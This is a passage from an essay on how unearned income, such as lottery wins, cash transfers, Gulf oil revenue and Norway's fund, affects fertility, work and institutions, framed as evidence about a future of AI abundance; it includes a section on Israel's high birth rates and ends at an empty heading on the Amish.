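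Winners of a much older lottery also had more children. In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away land by lottery, and a typical winning plot was worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay. Bleakley and Ferrie, also cited by Cesarini and colleagues, found that winners had 0.18 more children than losers, a gap that persisted over 18 years. But Georgia in the 1830s was very different from a modern rich country, and children there may have been cheaper to raise or more useful on the land.

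Tsai and colleagues also calculate that the wealth elasticity of fertility is 0.04 to 0.05. If that held at every level of wealth, doubling a country's wealth would raise births by about 3 percent, for example from 1.4 children per woman to about 1.45. Reaching the replacement rate of 2.1 would take more than 3,000 times the country's present wealth. Tsai and colleagues cite a higher elasticity, 0.13, from a study of American homeowners whose houses gained value. With that figure, it would take about 23 times. Neither figure is reliable over so large a range, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how weak the effect is. Wealth alone seems unable to lower birth rates much or raise them to replacement.

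Higher pay has a different effect, as the theory predicts. Cesarini and colleagues reviewed 20 other studies of income and family life, most of which relied on events such as job losses that change what people earn. Higher income generally went with more births among men, but many of the studies found that it went with fewer among women. Female lottery winners, whose prizes did not raise the pay they would lose by taking time off work, showed no sign of having fewer children.

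### Births after regular payments

A windfall is a single payment, but a society living on what machines produce would presumably pay people regularly, as a few American programmes have done.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a state investment fund ($1,606 in 2019). Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly (2020), in *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility*, compared births in Alaska with those in other states, partly by building a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of states that resembled it before the dividend began. They concluded that the dividend raised fertility and shortened the gap between births, mainly among women aged 20 to 44. Cowan and Douds found that births rose in the two years after larger dividends, with bigger increases among poorer residents.

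But infants also receive the Alaskan dividend, so a couple who have a baby add another yearly payment to their household. At the 2019 rate, a child would bring in about $29,000 by the age of 18. The dividend therefore both raises D and lowers g, the cost of goods for a child, and either change could explain the rise in births. This makes the Alaskan result weaker evidence about the effect of wealth than the lottery results, even though it covers a whole state.

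The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, began sharing casino profits among its members in 1996. The payments came every December at first, and later every June and December. A member who received every payment would have received about $100,000 in total by 2006. Singh, Gemmill and Bruckner (2023) used the timing of the payments in *Casino-based cash transfers and fertility among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians*. They counted the conceptions that led to live births in each month from 1990 to 2006, and used births to white women in the same counties, who received no payments, to remove seasonal patterns.

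Cherokee women aged 20 or over normally had about nine such conceptions a month. The number was 1.74 higher one month after a payment and 1.60 higher three months after. Over 20 payments, that comes to roughly 70 more births, mostly first children. Teenagers showed no change.

This design is good at detecting when people conceive, but it is poor at showing how many children they end up with. If a couple conceived in July instead of September because they had money in July, that would appear as an increase. Earlier research found that accidental deaths among young Cherokee people were also more common in the months of the payments. The statistical evidence is thin too, because the researchers looked at four delays in two age groups and the two positive results were only just statistically significant.

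Randomized trials avoid these problems. In Baby's First Years, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers in four parts of the United States who had recently given birth and had incomes below the poverty line. They randomly assigned 400 to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20. The larger payment raised family income by 18 percent on average. Costanzo, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Research Note on Unconditional Cash Transfers and Fertility* that after three years 25.8 percent of the high-payment mothers had had another baby, against 23.7 percent of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance. The gap in pregnancies was wider, at 33.8 against 28.0 percent on one measure, but it was not statistically significant either.

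The trial could have missed a real effect, because it did not have a good chance of detecting differences smaller than about eight percentage points. All the women were already mothers, with 2.5 children on average, and other studies have found that first births respond most. A study of a shorter programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, which paid poor households $400 a month for nine months, did find more pregnancies.

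OpenResearch ran the largest experiment, which took place in Texas and Illinois. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, founded the non-profit, according to The 19th (2024), an American news site. From 2020 to 2023, 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Average household income was $29,900 before the trial, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40 percent.

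In July 2025, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues published the trial's results on childbearing in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*. They found no effect on births in either surveys or government records. Their estimates ruled out an increase of more than 0.02 or 0.03 children per person, which is around 15 percent. The money also didn't change how much people said they wanted a pregnancy in the coming year. Recipients reported slightly more positive pregnancy tests and, among those who had been pregnant, more abortions, but neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of outcomes they examined.

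This doesn't contradict the lottery studies, because the payments were too small to produce a detectable effect. Over three years recipients got about $34,000 more than the control group. At the combined lottery rate of 0.0095 children per $100,000, that should produce about 0.003 extra children per recipient, far too few for the trial to detect. Even the higher Swedish rate predicts only 0.007. The trial does count against large effects in either direction, since a sudden two-fifths rise in income didn't make people much more or less inclined to have children.

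### What people did about work

Money had a clearer effect on work than on births. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues summarise earlier research on lottery winners in *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, their plan for the Texas and Illinois trial. In Massachusetts, winners' earnings fell by about 11 percent of the extra income from the prize, and by more among those aged 55 to 65. In Sweden, winners' yearly pre-tax earnings fell by about 1.1 percent of the prize, mainly because they worked fewer hours.

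Miller and colleagues describe the Swedish response as much smaller, but the two percentages have different bases. The American one compares a fall in income with a rise in income, while the Swedish one compares a single year's fall in earnings with the entire prize. If a Swedish winner spreads a million kronor over 20 years at 2 percent interest, it provides about 61,000 kronor a year, and the 11,000 kronor of lost earnings is 18 percent of that. On this basis, the Swedes cut back slightly more than the Americans.

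*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that in the Texas and Illinois trial, recipients' own earnings and other income fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group, or 16 cents for each dollar they received. The fall was 28 cents per dollar when partners and other adults in the household were included. In three different settings, then, people used between a tenth and a fifth of their unearned income to work less themselves, and spent or saved the rest.

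Labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower among recipients than in the control group, and recipients worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. The effects on income and work grew over the three years, which suggests a longer programme might have had larger effects. However, wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly at the time, so recipients who earned less than the control group did not necessarily earn less than before.

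Vivalt and colleagues examined whether recipients of a basic income used the time to study, start companies or look for better jobs, as some people hope they will. The data came from surveys, official records and a phone app on which people recorded how they had spent the day. Leisure increased more than any other use of time, while time spent looking for work or on self-improvement barely changed. Recipients who were out of work stayed out 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8 months, but did not end up in better jobs.

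Recipients became more interested in running a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they were no more likely to start a business. College records showed no significant increase in studying overall, although the estimates were larger for younger recipients and spending on education and training rose. Some of these plans may have needed more than three years, or more than $1,000 a month, to produce results.

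Of the payments studied here, this one best supports the claim that money weakens effort. Recipients worked less and mostly rested. But their income and hours fell only moderately, by around 5 to 6 percent, and most recipients kept working. Working an hour less in a low-paid job is also a rather poor measure of lost ambition. In interviews, many single parents said they had cut or changed their work to be there for their children. The diaries did not show more time spent on childcare, but Krause and colleagues point out that such time is hard to record, because parents often look after children while doing something else.

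Older experiments found larger reductions in work among mothers. Between 1968 and 1980, the US government tested a negative income tax, which tops up the incomes of poor families and withdraws the money as they earn more. Working hours fell by 5 to 8 percent among men, 7 to 13 percent among single mothers, and 17 to 21 percent among married mothers. These numbers overstate the effect of unearned income alone, because withdrawing the money as earnings rose also made work less rewarding. Many participants also dropped out or misreported their incomes.

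Alaska's dividend does not appear to have reduced employment. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* compares Alaska with a weighted average of other states and finds the same share of people in work. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Some people may have moved from full-time to part-time jobs, while others who would not otherwise have worked took part-time jobs. Feinberg and Kuehn used a different survey and found that the dividend reduced hours worked.

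Alaska may differ from the trial because everyone there gets the money. When a whole state receives a dividend, people spend some of it in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. The Alaskan data fit this explanation because employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere. Individual Alaskans may well have wanted to work a little less, as the lottery winners did, while employers wanted to hire more people.

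That second effect might disappear under AI abundance. If robots cooked the food and stocked the shelves, extra spending would create work for robots rather than people. Alaska's unchanged employment is therefore less reassuring than it seems, and its dividend was also too small to live on.

### When everybody has the money

Most of these payments were far smaller than what AI abundance would provide. A person cannot live well on $333 or even $1,000 a month. Someone who knows the money will stop in three years has good reason to keep a job, and a child needs support for much longer than that. The trials are useful evidence of how people behave when life becomes somewhat easier for a while, but they don't test how people would behave under lasting abundance.

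Some of the Swedish winners came closer. One version of the Triss prize pays between 10,000 and 50,000 kronor a month for 10 to 50 years. The median adult had less than 15,000 kronor a month to spend in 2010, so many of these winners could have stopped working and still had more to spend than most adults. The fertility study included only 266 of these monthly winners, but their prizes were so large that they supplied about a third of the information behind its estimates. Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that monthly prizes affect people differently from lump sums. They also report that Swedish winners cut back their work only modestly, and that the reduction stayed roughly constant over the years.

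The lottery results are less reassuring about births, because a winner becomes richer than other people. If a prize helps a man marry by making him richer than his rivals, giving everyone the same prize would not improve his chances. Cesarini and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably an upper limit on the effect of a general rise in wealth. Their data also fit a more hopeful explanation, that a man needs a certain level of financial security before he can marry. In that case, making everyone secure would increase marriages. Poorer men seemed to respond most, which is compatible with both explanations.

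Lottery studies also can't measure how a general rise in wealth would affect house prices, because there are too few winners in any city to change them. If every family in a city became richer, they would bid against one another for the same land.

A few programmes have paid nearly everyone. Iran's began in 2011 and sent cash to more than 70 million people, worth 28 percent of the median household income per person. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, cited by Miller and colleagues, found no effect on the share of people working or looking for work. People under 30 worked slightly less, but the change could have been due to chance. The payments partly made up for cuts to subsidies on fuel and other goods, so families gained less than the full amount. In a smaller-scale case in South Africa, however, working-age adults in three-generation households worked much less after an older member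 began to receive a pension.

Wages were also still available in all of these studies. A lottery winner who stays at home with a baby still gives up a salary, and an Alaskan who wants more money can still work for it. If AI did nearly all the work, people might have plenty of unearned income and almost no wage to give up. These studies tested only the effect of raising D, not the separate effect of lowering w.

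Finally, the recipients lived among people who had jobs. The Texas and Illinois trial spread its 1,000 recipients over 19 counties, where their friends still went to work, schools still prepared their children for careers, and people without jobs probably still had to explain why. People who work when the money makes it optional may do so for companionship, status or habit. A trial of this size cannot show how long those reasons would last if their neighbours stopped working too.

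## The Gulf monarchies: citizens who live on oil revenue

The Persian Gulf monarchies of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which together form the Gulf Cooperation Council, sell oil and gas for far more than it costs to extract them. For half a century, their governments have passed much of the difference on to citizens. These countries are the nearest existing case of whole populations, rather than a few lottery winners, living largely on income they do not earn.

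Oil money arrived suddenly, as the price of a barrel rose from about $2.50 before the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 to more than $11 the following January. According to *The Fertility Revolution of the Arab Countries Following the Arab Spring*, an article in the journal Middle East Policy, Gulf governments then gave most citizens public-sector jobs with high salaries and early retirement. They also paid for health care and schooling, subsidised food and energy, built housing for families, and paid marriage grants and child allowances. Migrants from poorer countries supplied cheap domestic help.

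Alaska's dividend is unconditional cash, but Gulf citizens receive much of their share as a salary, so they at least have to hold a job. The other benefits also differ somewhat from a lottery prize. In the formula for family size, a marriage grant adds to D, but free schools and child allowances lower g, the cost of goods for a child, and a live-in nanny lowers t, the hours of care a parent has to supply. All of these should raise births, so the Gulf is a test of a generous package of benefits rather than of money alone.

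### From seven children to three

Published fertility rates for the Gulf countries understate citizens' fertility because they include foreign residents, who have few children there. Saudi Arabia's rate for all women was 2.0 in 2024, according to the General Authority for Statistics' *Population Estimates Publication 2024*. For Saudi women it was 2.7 and for foreign women 0.8. The overall rate would wrongly suggest that Saudis had fallen below replacement. The table, from the *Middle East Policy* article, gives total fertility rates for citizens only.

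| Year | Saudi Arabia | Kuwait | Oman | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 1980 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| About 1990 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 2000 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 2020 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

In the 1970s, when births were falling in most developing countries, Saudi, Kuwaiti and Omani women continued to have about seven children each. More of those children survived. Saudi Arabia's death rate dropped from 21.4 per thousand people in 1970 to 7.0 in 1990, which would normally lead parents to have fewer children.

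The demographers Youssef Courbage and Philippe Fargues attributed the delay to how the oil money was spent. *Fertility in Qatar and in Other GCC States* (De Bel-Air, 2020) summarises their argument that state benefits covered part of the cost of a large family and slowed women's entry into paid work. Gulf countries were building cities and industries as fast as anywhere, but births did not fall as they usually do during such changes. In terms of the formula, a wife who would not have earned a wage gave up no pay by having another child. Governments also wanted more citizens, partly to replace foreign workers eventually.

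Oil cannot explain the whole delay. In 1980 the fertility rate was 7.3 in Jordan, which has almost no oil, and 6.9 in Morocco. Jordan did receive oil money indirectly, through aid and the wages its workers sent home from the Gulf. Between 1980 and 1990 the rate fell by 1.5 children in Jordan and 2.4 in Morocco, but by only 0.3 in Saudi Arabia. Oil wealth seems to have postponed the decline by about ten years. Fertility fell first in Bahrain, which had the least oil of the Gulf monarchies, though Bahrain also had a family planning association from 1975.

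### Schooling, marriage and the price of oil

When the decline came, it was fast. Saudi women's fertility fell by three children in the 1990s alone, and researchers have offered several explanations.

Later marriage is the most direct explanation for the fall in births, since nearly all Gulf births take place within marriage. According to De Bel-Air, the share of Saudi women aged 15 to 24 who had ever married fell from 41 percent in 1992 to 23 percent in 2010. Fargues (2019) reports in *Empowering Women and Fostering Fertility* that women's average age at first marriage in Qatar rose from 19 in 1986 to 25 in 2004, and that the fall in births there was entirely among women under 35.

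Schooling probably accounts for some of the delay in marriage. Hardly any Qatari women born before 1942 went to university, but 60 percent of those born in the mid-1970s did. Al Awad and Chartouni (2014), in *Explaining the decline in fertility among citizens of the GCC countries*, analysed a household survey from the UAE and found two main causes of the decline in fertility, which were women's education and late marriage or late first births. They argued that the cost of children hardly mattered because the state bore so much of it.

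The evidence on schooling is less clear elsewhere. Fargues found that in 2005–2009 Qatari women with a university education had a total fertility rate of 3.05, almost the same as the 3.02 for women with only primary schooling. Among married Omani women, the gap between the least and most educated shrank from almost four children in 1993 to about one in 2010. If schooling lowered births only by changing each student's own plans, graduates should still have much smaller families. Schooling may instead have changed what everyone, including women who left school early, considers a normal age to marry and a normal number of children.

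Of the explanations for the fall in Gulf fertility, cheaper oil matters most to the argument about wealth. Oil prices dropped sharply in the second half of the 1980s, just as births were starting to fall, and Courbage thought the resulting loss of income must have contributed. If he was right, Gulf citizens had fewer children partly because they became poorer, the reverse of what Polybius would have expected. Prices fell again in the 1990s, from about $41 a barrel in 1992 to $22 in 1998 (in 2022 dollars), and unemployment among Gulf citizens rose. But Saudi and Kuwaiti fertility kept falling between 2003 and 2014, even though oil was expensive for most of those years. Cheap oil may therefore have hastened the decline, but it was not the main cause.

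The Middle East Policy article gives women's employment more weight than their education in explaining the fall in fertility. This can't be right for the 1990s, when Saudi fertility fell most and few Saudi women had jobs. It is more plausible for recent years. The number of Saudi women in private-sector jobs rose from 542,000 in 2018 to 997,000 in 2024, while the official fertility rate for Saudi citizens fell from 3.4 to 2.7. Fargues found a similar relationship in Qatar, where women who were working or looking for work had a fertility rate of 2.74, against 3.59 for other women. Causation could run both ways, since women with more children have less time for a job.

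Schooling and later marriage seem to explain the fall in Gulf birth rates better than the price of oil does. Wealth still can't be ruled out as a cause, because oil money paid for the schools and universities. It may have kept birth rates high at first by making children cheaper to raise, and later helped lower them by changing women's lives.

### Oman's extra children

Omani fertility rose by almost a third in less than a decade. GLMM's *Oman*, a table from the Gulf Labour Markets and Migration research programme, gives the official rates for Omani women as 3.1 in 2007 and 4.0 in 2015. The rate was still 4.0 in 2017 but had fallen to 2.9 by 2023. Births increased most among women in their twenties and early thirties. (The size of the earlier decline is less certain. Health ministry records put the rate at 4.7 in 2000, well below the 6.2 in the table above.)

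Government policy doesn't easily explain this rise, because Oman was the only Gulf state with a programme to space out births. Marriage doesn't explain it either, since the share of Omani women who stayed single was growing in most age groups. High oil prices may have helped, but they did not raise births in Saudi Arabia.

De Bel-Air offers a tentative explanation based on inequality. Bride prices had soared, so marriage and a large family may have become affordable only for better-off Omanis. Her figures partly fit this explanation. Fertility among women with government jobs rose from 3.3 children per woman in 2003 to 4.1 in 2010, while among women in private firms it stayed just under two. But government jobs also offered steady pay and better maternity leave, so women who wanted large families may have sought them. The same gap would also follow from Goldin's argument about greedy jobs.

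Citizens of most Gulf monarchies still have fertility rates above replacement. The rate was 2.8 among Omani women in 2025, according to Muscat Daily's *Oman population reaches 5.36mn in 2025* (2026), and GLMM's *UAE* table gives 3.1 for Emirati women in 2022, down from 3.7 in 2016. Bahrain is the exception, at 2.0 in 2020. The National's *Reversing declining Emirati birth rate a major priority, says minister* (2025) reports that the Emirati government is worried enough about the decline among its citizens to plan a fertility strategy.

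After fifty years of state support, Saudi women have about one child more than American women. This counts against the idea that unearned income quickly destroys the wish for a family. Still, the Saudi fertility rate is less than half what it was in 1990, and nobody knows where it will level off.

### Government posts and foreign workers

Gulf citizens have largely left private-sector work to foreigners. In 2024 foreigners held 99.4 percent of private-sector jobs in Qatar, 95.8 percent in Kuwait and about four-fifths in Saudi Arabia and Oman, according to GLMM's *GCC* table on private employment. The International Monetary Fund's *Meeting the Employment Challenge in the GCC* (2012) estimated that the region had created about 7 million jobs in ten years and that fewer than 2 million had gone to citizens. Four in five employed Kuwaiti men worked for the government in 2022.

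Much of this is an ordinary response to pay, though it looks like the loss of effort that the moralists predicted. When the government offers a young Kuwaiti more money for a secure post, private work becomes unattractive even to someone ambitious. Private employers, for their part, can hire foreigners for less than citizens would accept. In Bahrain, where the state has less oil money to spend, 69 percent of employed citizens worked in the private sector in 2022. The arrangement still has drawbacks, including a heavy public wage bill and weak productivity growth (IMF 2015).

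Many citizens do not work at all. At the end of 2025, 49.5 percent of Saudis aged 15 or over had a job or were looking for one, the Saudi Gazette (2026) reports. In early 2026 the rate was about 64 percent for Saudi men and 94 percent for foreign men, most of whom are in the country only because they have a job, according to the statistics portal DataSaudi. American men are a better benchmark, and their rate is about 68 percent. The United States has many more pensioners, so Saudi men of working age probably do work somewhat less than their American counterparts, but most of them have a job or are looking for one.

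Recent employment figures also suggest that habits formed under oil wealth are not permanent. The number of Saudis in private jobs grew from 1.70 million in 2018 to 2.41 million in 2024, and the number of Emiratis rose almost fourfold in four years, to 132,000, according to GLMM. The number of Kuwaitis hardly changed. The Saudi and Emirati governments pushed firms to hire citizens, so the increases are not purely due to renewed enterprise.

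Wasseem Mina tested whether generous state benefits discourage Gulf citizens from working. He reports at the Economic Research Forum that labour market flexibility affected unemployment among young Gulf women, but benefits did not. Unemployment figures cover only people who want a job, so his result can't rule out that benefits persuade others to stop looking.

The political scientist Michael Ross argued that oil keeps women out of paid work by making imports cheap, which shrinks the factories that might have employed them, and by letting men support a family on one income. But *Is xenophobia fuelling female empowerment in the Gulf?* reports that employment has been rising among female citizens in countries that still live on oil. Oil may have delayed this rise, as it delayed the fall in births, but it did not prevent it.

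### Rentier states and the resource curse

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource instead of from taxes on its citizens' work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the idea to Iran in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani extended it to the Arab world in *The Rentier State* (1987). The theory's main claim is that oil income frees a government from having to bargain with taxpayers, who historically often demanded a say in return for their money. The government can also spend some of that income on keeping citizens content. Beblawi also thought that people in such states come to see income as a matter of luck or position, with little connection to work, and he called this a "rentier mentality".

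The political claim has had more testing. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. He suggested three possible reasons: oil governments tax little and spend freely, they can afford strong security forces, and their citizens don't move into the industrial and professional jobs that encouraged demands for democracy elsewhere. Researchers call this pattern the political resource curse.

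Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), arguing that oil countries may have been autocratic for older reasons. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from before they had any oil, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies took most of the profit until governments seized control of the industry in the 1970s. When they looked only at later years, the harmful effect on democracy reappeared. Their reply is reasonable, but it relies on a few decades of evidence from a fairly small number of oil states.

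The Gulf supports Haber and Menaldo's objection. The families that rule Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman came to power in the eighteenth century, so oil did not create their monarchies, though it may well have preserved them. Oman's dynasty has lasted more than twice Ibn Khaldun's limit of 120 years. Kuwait is also a partial exception to the theory, because its citizens pay no income tax but had an elected parliament for most of the period from 1963 to 2024, when the emir suspended it.

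Institutions can also work well without democracy. In Transparency International's 2024 corruption index, which relies on the opinions of experts and business people, the UAE scored 68 out of 100, ahead of Spain on 56, while Kuwait scored only 46. The UAE and Kuwait have both lived on oil for decades, so oil revenue alone does not determine how honest a government is.

The claim about wealth is also that institutions decay, which they can do only if they were once better. Most Gulf states had few schools, hospitals or ministries before oil, and oil money built them. Easy revenue may have stopped the region's political institutions from developing, but that differs from the decline Ibn Khaldun described, in which the third generation squanders what the first made.

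### Norway

Norway discovered a large oilfield in 1969, when it already had a long-established democracy, a competent civil service and citizens used to paying taxes. It now puts the state's oil income into an investment fund worth roughly $2 trillion. Since 2001 a budget guideline has limited withdrawals in normal years to the fund's expected real return, currently estimated at 3 percent. Norwegians receive no dividend from the fund and still pay high taxes. About four in five of those aged 20 to 64 have a job, and women are almost as likely to work as men.

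The contrast fits *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), in which Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik argued that resources slow economic growth only where institutions are already weak. Norway is only a partial test of life on unearned income, because oil money pays for just about a quarter of government spending. In a bestseller whose title means "The Country That Became Too Rich" (2025), the economist Martin Bech Holte blamed the fund for wasteful public spending, high sick leave and slow productivity growth. These complaints are legitimate, but the country is still well run, if a little careless.

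Norway's total fertility rate is about 1.4, half that of Saudi citizens. Norwegians have kept their institutions and their jobs but have fewer children than Saudis, whose record on private-sector work and political freedom is weaker. Oil wealth evidently does not push reproduction, effort and institutions in the same direction, and what a country was like before the money came seems to matter a great deal.

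### Skyscrapers and reactors

The Gulf monarchies have kept taking on ambitious building projects despite their unearned income. Dubai built the Burj Khalifa, which at 828 metres was the tallest building in the world when it opened in 2010. The UAE began building its first nuclear power station in 2012 and had all four reactors running by 2024. They now supply about a quarter of its electricity. Some plans were too ambitious, and Saudi Arabia has had to cut back The Line, a city planned as a single strip 170 kilometres long.

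These projects are evidence of ambition in the rulers and planners who ordered them, but much weaker evidence of ambition in ordinary citizens. A South Korean company led the construction of the reactors, and migrant labourers did most of the building work in Dubai. A rich society can evidently keep attempting difficult things when few of its own people do the work.

### What carries over to AI abundance

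Citizens of the Gulf monarchies already have others to cook, clean, drive and build for them at low cost, much as robots might in an age of AI abundance. Fargues found that Qatari households with two or more domestic workers had a fertility rate of 3.82 in 2005–2009, against 3.19 for those with one and 0.37 for those with none. This is weak evidence that help raises births, because almost every Qatari couple hires someone once a baby arrives, which may explain the very low rate among households without workers. Al Awad and Chartouni also found more children in Emirati households with more domestic workers, but their result has the same problem.

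Religion is an alternative explanation for high Gulf fertility, and it may help to explain why Saudis have more children than Norwegians. Islam encourages marriage and large families, and Gulf states restrict childbearing outside marriage. But religion doesn't explain why Saudis have so many fewer children than their parents did. Saudi Arabia was as Muslim in 2000 as in 1990, yet its women had three fewer children on average.

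The effect of gender law is harder to separate from that of oil. Until 2018 Saudi women could not legally drive, and rules on segregation and male guardianship closed many jobs to them. A woman who is barred from most work gives up little pay by having a sixth child, whether or not her country is rich. These laws could therefore have caused some of the effect that Courbage and Fargues attributed to oil money. Under AI abundance, women might also give up little pay by having children, but the reason would be that nobody's work paid much, and they would be free to spend their time on something else.

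Migrant labour complicates the evidence on effort. Foreign workers accept wages that few citizens would, so an unemployed Saudi may be rejecting low pay rather than work itself. Robots could undercut people in the same way. But a Gulf citizen who wants a career can usually still find one in government, because the state reserves posts for citizens, and many young people study for years to get them. If machines also did the office work, those posts would serve only to give people something to do.

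## Israel and the Amish: high birth rates amid prosperity

Israel grew rich mainly through its people's work, whereas Gulf citizens owe much of their comfort to oil, and it still has the highest fertility in the OECD. In *How Israel Defied the Second Demographic Transition*, the economic historian Spitzer (2026) puts its total fertility rate in 2023 at 2.85 children per woman, almost one more than in Mexico, which ranks second. The Amish, a Christian group in the United States and Canada who restrict the technology they use, have larger families still. Both cases bear on whether wealth lowers birth rates, and also on whether humanity could dwindle away, since a small group that keeps growing may eventually outnumber everyone else.

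### Fertility by religious observance

Israel's statistics office combines birth records with a survey in which Jews describe how religious they are. The table gives total fertility rates from *Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025). Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, live largely in their own neighbourhoods, accept their rabbis' authority and regard religious study as a man's main calling.

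| Jewish women, by self-described observance | 1979–1981 | 2001–2003 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Traditional, not very religious | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Traditional and religious | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Religious | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Haredi | 6.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| All | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The estimated Haredi fertility rate depends on who counts as Haredi. In *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, Regev and Miletzky (2026) identify Haredim from government records of schooling and residence instead of a survey, and estimate a rate of 6.2, the lowest in 40 years.

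Haredi families are large but mostly not rich. Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* reports that 33 percent of them were poor in 2023, against 14 percent of other Jewish families, and that only 54 percent of Haredi men have jobs. So they provide little evidence about how wealth affects birth rates, even though they live in a rich country. Religious Jews outside the Haredi community are a better test, because most of them work, study and serve in the army alongside other Israelis. They have 3.7 children per woman.

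Secular women are perhaps the best test, because their lives most resemble those of people in other rich countries. Their fertility rate of 2.0 is just under replacement, but Spitzer points out that Israel would still have the highest fertility in the OECD if its whole population were Jewish and secular.

### Religion, norms, war and state support

Religion accounts for much of the variation among Israeli Jews, since fertility rises with each level of observance. But it can't directly explain why secular Israelis have more children than secular people elsewhere. Being religious also doesn't reliably keep births high. Fertility among Israel's Muslim women fell from 3.29 to 2.71 between 2016 and 2025 (Weinreb, *Israel 2025*, 2025). In Yemen, one of the most fertile Muslim countries, childbearing has fallen by more than half in 30 years (Okun, *Faith & Fertility in Israel*, 2024).

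The usual explanation for secular Israelis' high fertility is an old Jewish tradition of valuing large families. Spitzer doubts this, at least in its simple form. In 1960 Israel's fertility rate was 3.87, much like the rates in Ireland, Canada and the United States, so any unusually strong wish for children had no visible effect then. Israel stood out only in the last decades of the twentieth century, when fertility collapsed elsewhere. The changes in other OECD countries after 1960 suggest that Israel's rate should have fallen to about 1.46 by 2023.

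This objection does not rule out family norms as an explanation, but it leaves open why Israelis kept a norm of two or three children that Canadians and Irish people also had and then gave up. One possible reason is that three children look ordinary to secular Israelis because they have religious relatives, colleagues and neighbours with big families. That would fit the studies finding that people's fertility choices influence those around them, although none of those studies tests this explanation for Israel.

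*The Modernity Trap* (Slätis, 2026) also credits religion and culture for Israel's high fertility. Slätis built an index of modernity from education, income and urbanization in 161 countries, and Israel's fertility was far higher than its score would predict. This confirms that Israel is unusual but doesn't identify the cause, because religion and culture are only his explanation for the gap.

A third idea is that Israelis have more children because their country is under threat, either to replace possible losses or out of national feeling. Weinreb found a small rise in Jewish births starting about 11 months after the Gaza war began, but a similar rise followed the Covid pandemic, so the war may have affected only the timing of births. Differences between groups within Israel also fit the idea poorly. Haredim have the largest families, yet only 2,560 Haredi men entered military service in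 2024. Men from the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority, are subject to conscription, yet Druze women had a fertility rate of just 1.69 in 2025, according to All Israel News. South Korea and Taiwan also have dangerous neighbours, and their fertility is among the lowest in the world.

Israel's state support for fertility treatment is unusually generous. Public insurance covers in vitro fertilisation until a woman has two children, usually up to the age of 45. Roughly one Israeli birth in 20 results from such treatment. Without those births, the national fertility rate would have been about 2.7 instead of 2.85, so the direct effect is small. Druze and Christian citizens have the same entitlement but far fewer children than Jews. Treatment may still matter for women who start having children late, as many secular Israelis do.

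Money has had a modest effect on Haredi births. Ynetnews' *Israel’s high birth rate masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn* reports that the government cut child allowances sharply in the early 2000s, and that employment among Haredi women rose from 47 to 81 percent. In the formula for family size, the cuts raised *g*, the cost of a child's goods, and the rise in employment meant that more mothers could lose pay by having a child. Both changes should lower births, and Haredi fertility did fall from 7.2 to 6.5 children per woman between 2000 and 2022, but by less than experts had expected.

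None of these explanations is sufficient alone. A family norm maintained by religious Israelis and partly shared by secular ones seems the most plausible, mainly because the alternatives don't fit Israel's minorities.

### Whether secular Israelis are only late

Israel's exception may be temporary. Weinreb compared surveys taken at five-year intervals and found that non-religious Jewish women aged 30 to 34 had an average of 1.42 children in 2004, 1.17 in 2019 and 0.87 in 2024. Earlier groups made up for a late start by having more children in their late thirties and early forties, which Spitzer says has happened in no other Western country. Weinreb doubts that today's younger women can do the same, because conception becomes much harder with age.

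He projects that women now in their late twenties will end up with about 1.7 children if they are not religious, 2.3 if they are religious and 4.3 if they are Haredi. If he is right, secular Israelis will soon have about as many children as northern Europeans, and prosperity will seem to have lowered their birth rate too, a few decades later.

The projection will be too low if women postpone births further but still have them, because it multiplies the number of children they have had so far by the growth seen in slightly older groups. The Haredi estimates are also uncertain because the samples are small. In 2024 the survey average for Haredi women aged 25 to 29 was 2.0 children, plus or minus 0.45. Still, births at ages 30 to 34 have fallen at every level of observance, and making up the difference would take an unprecedented number of late births.

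### The Amish

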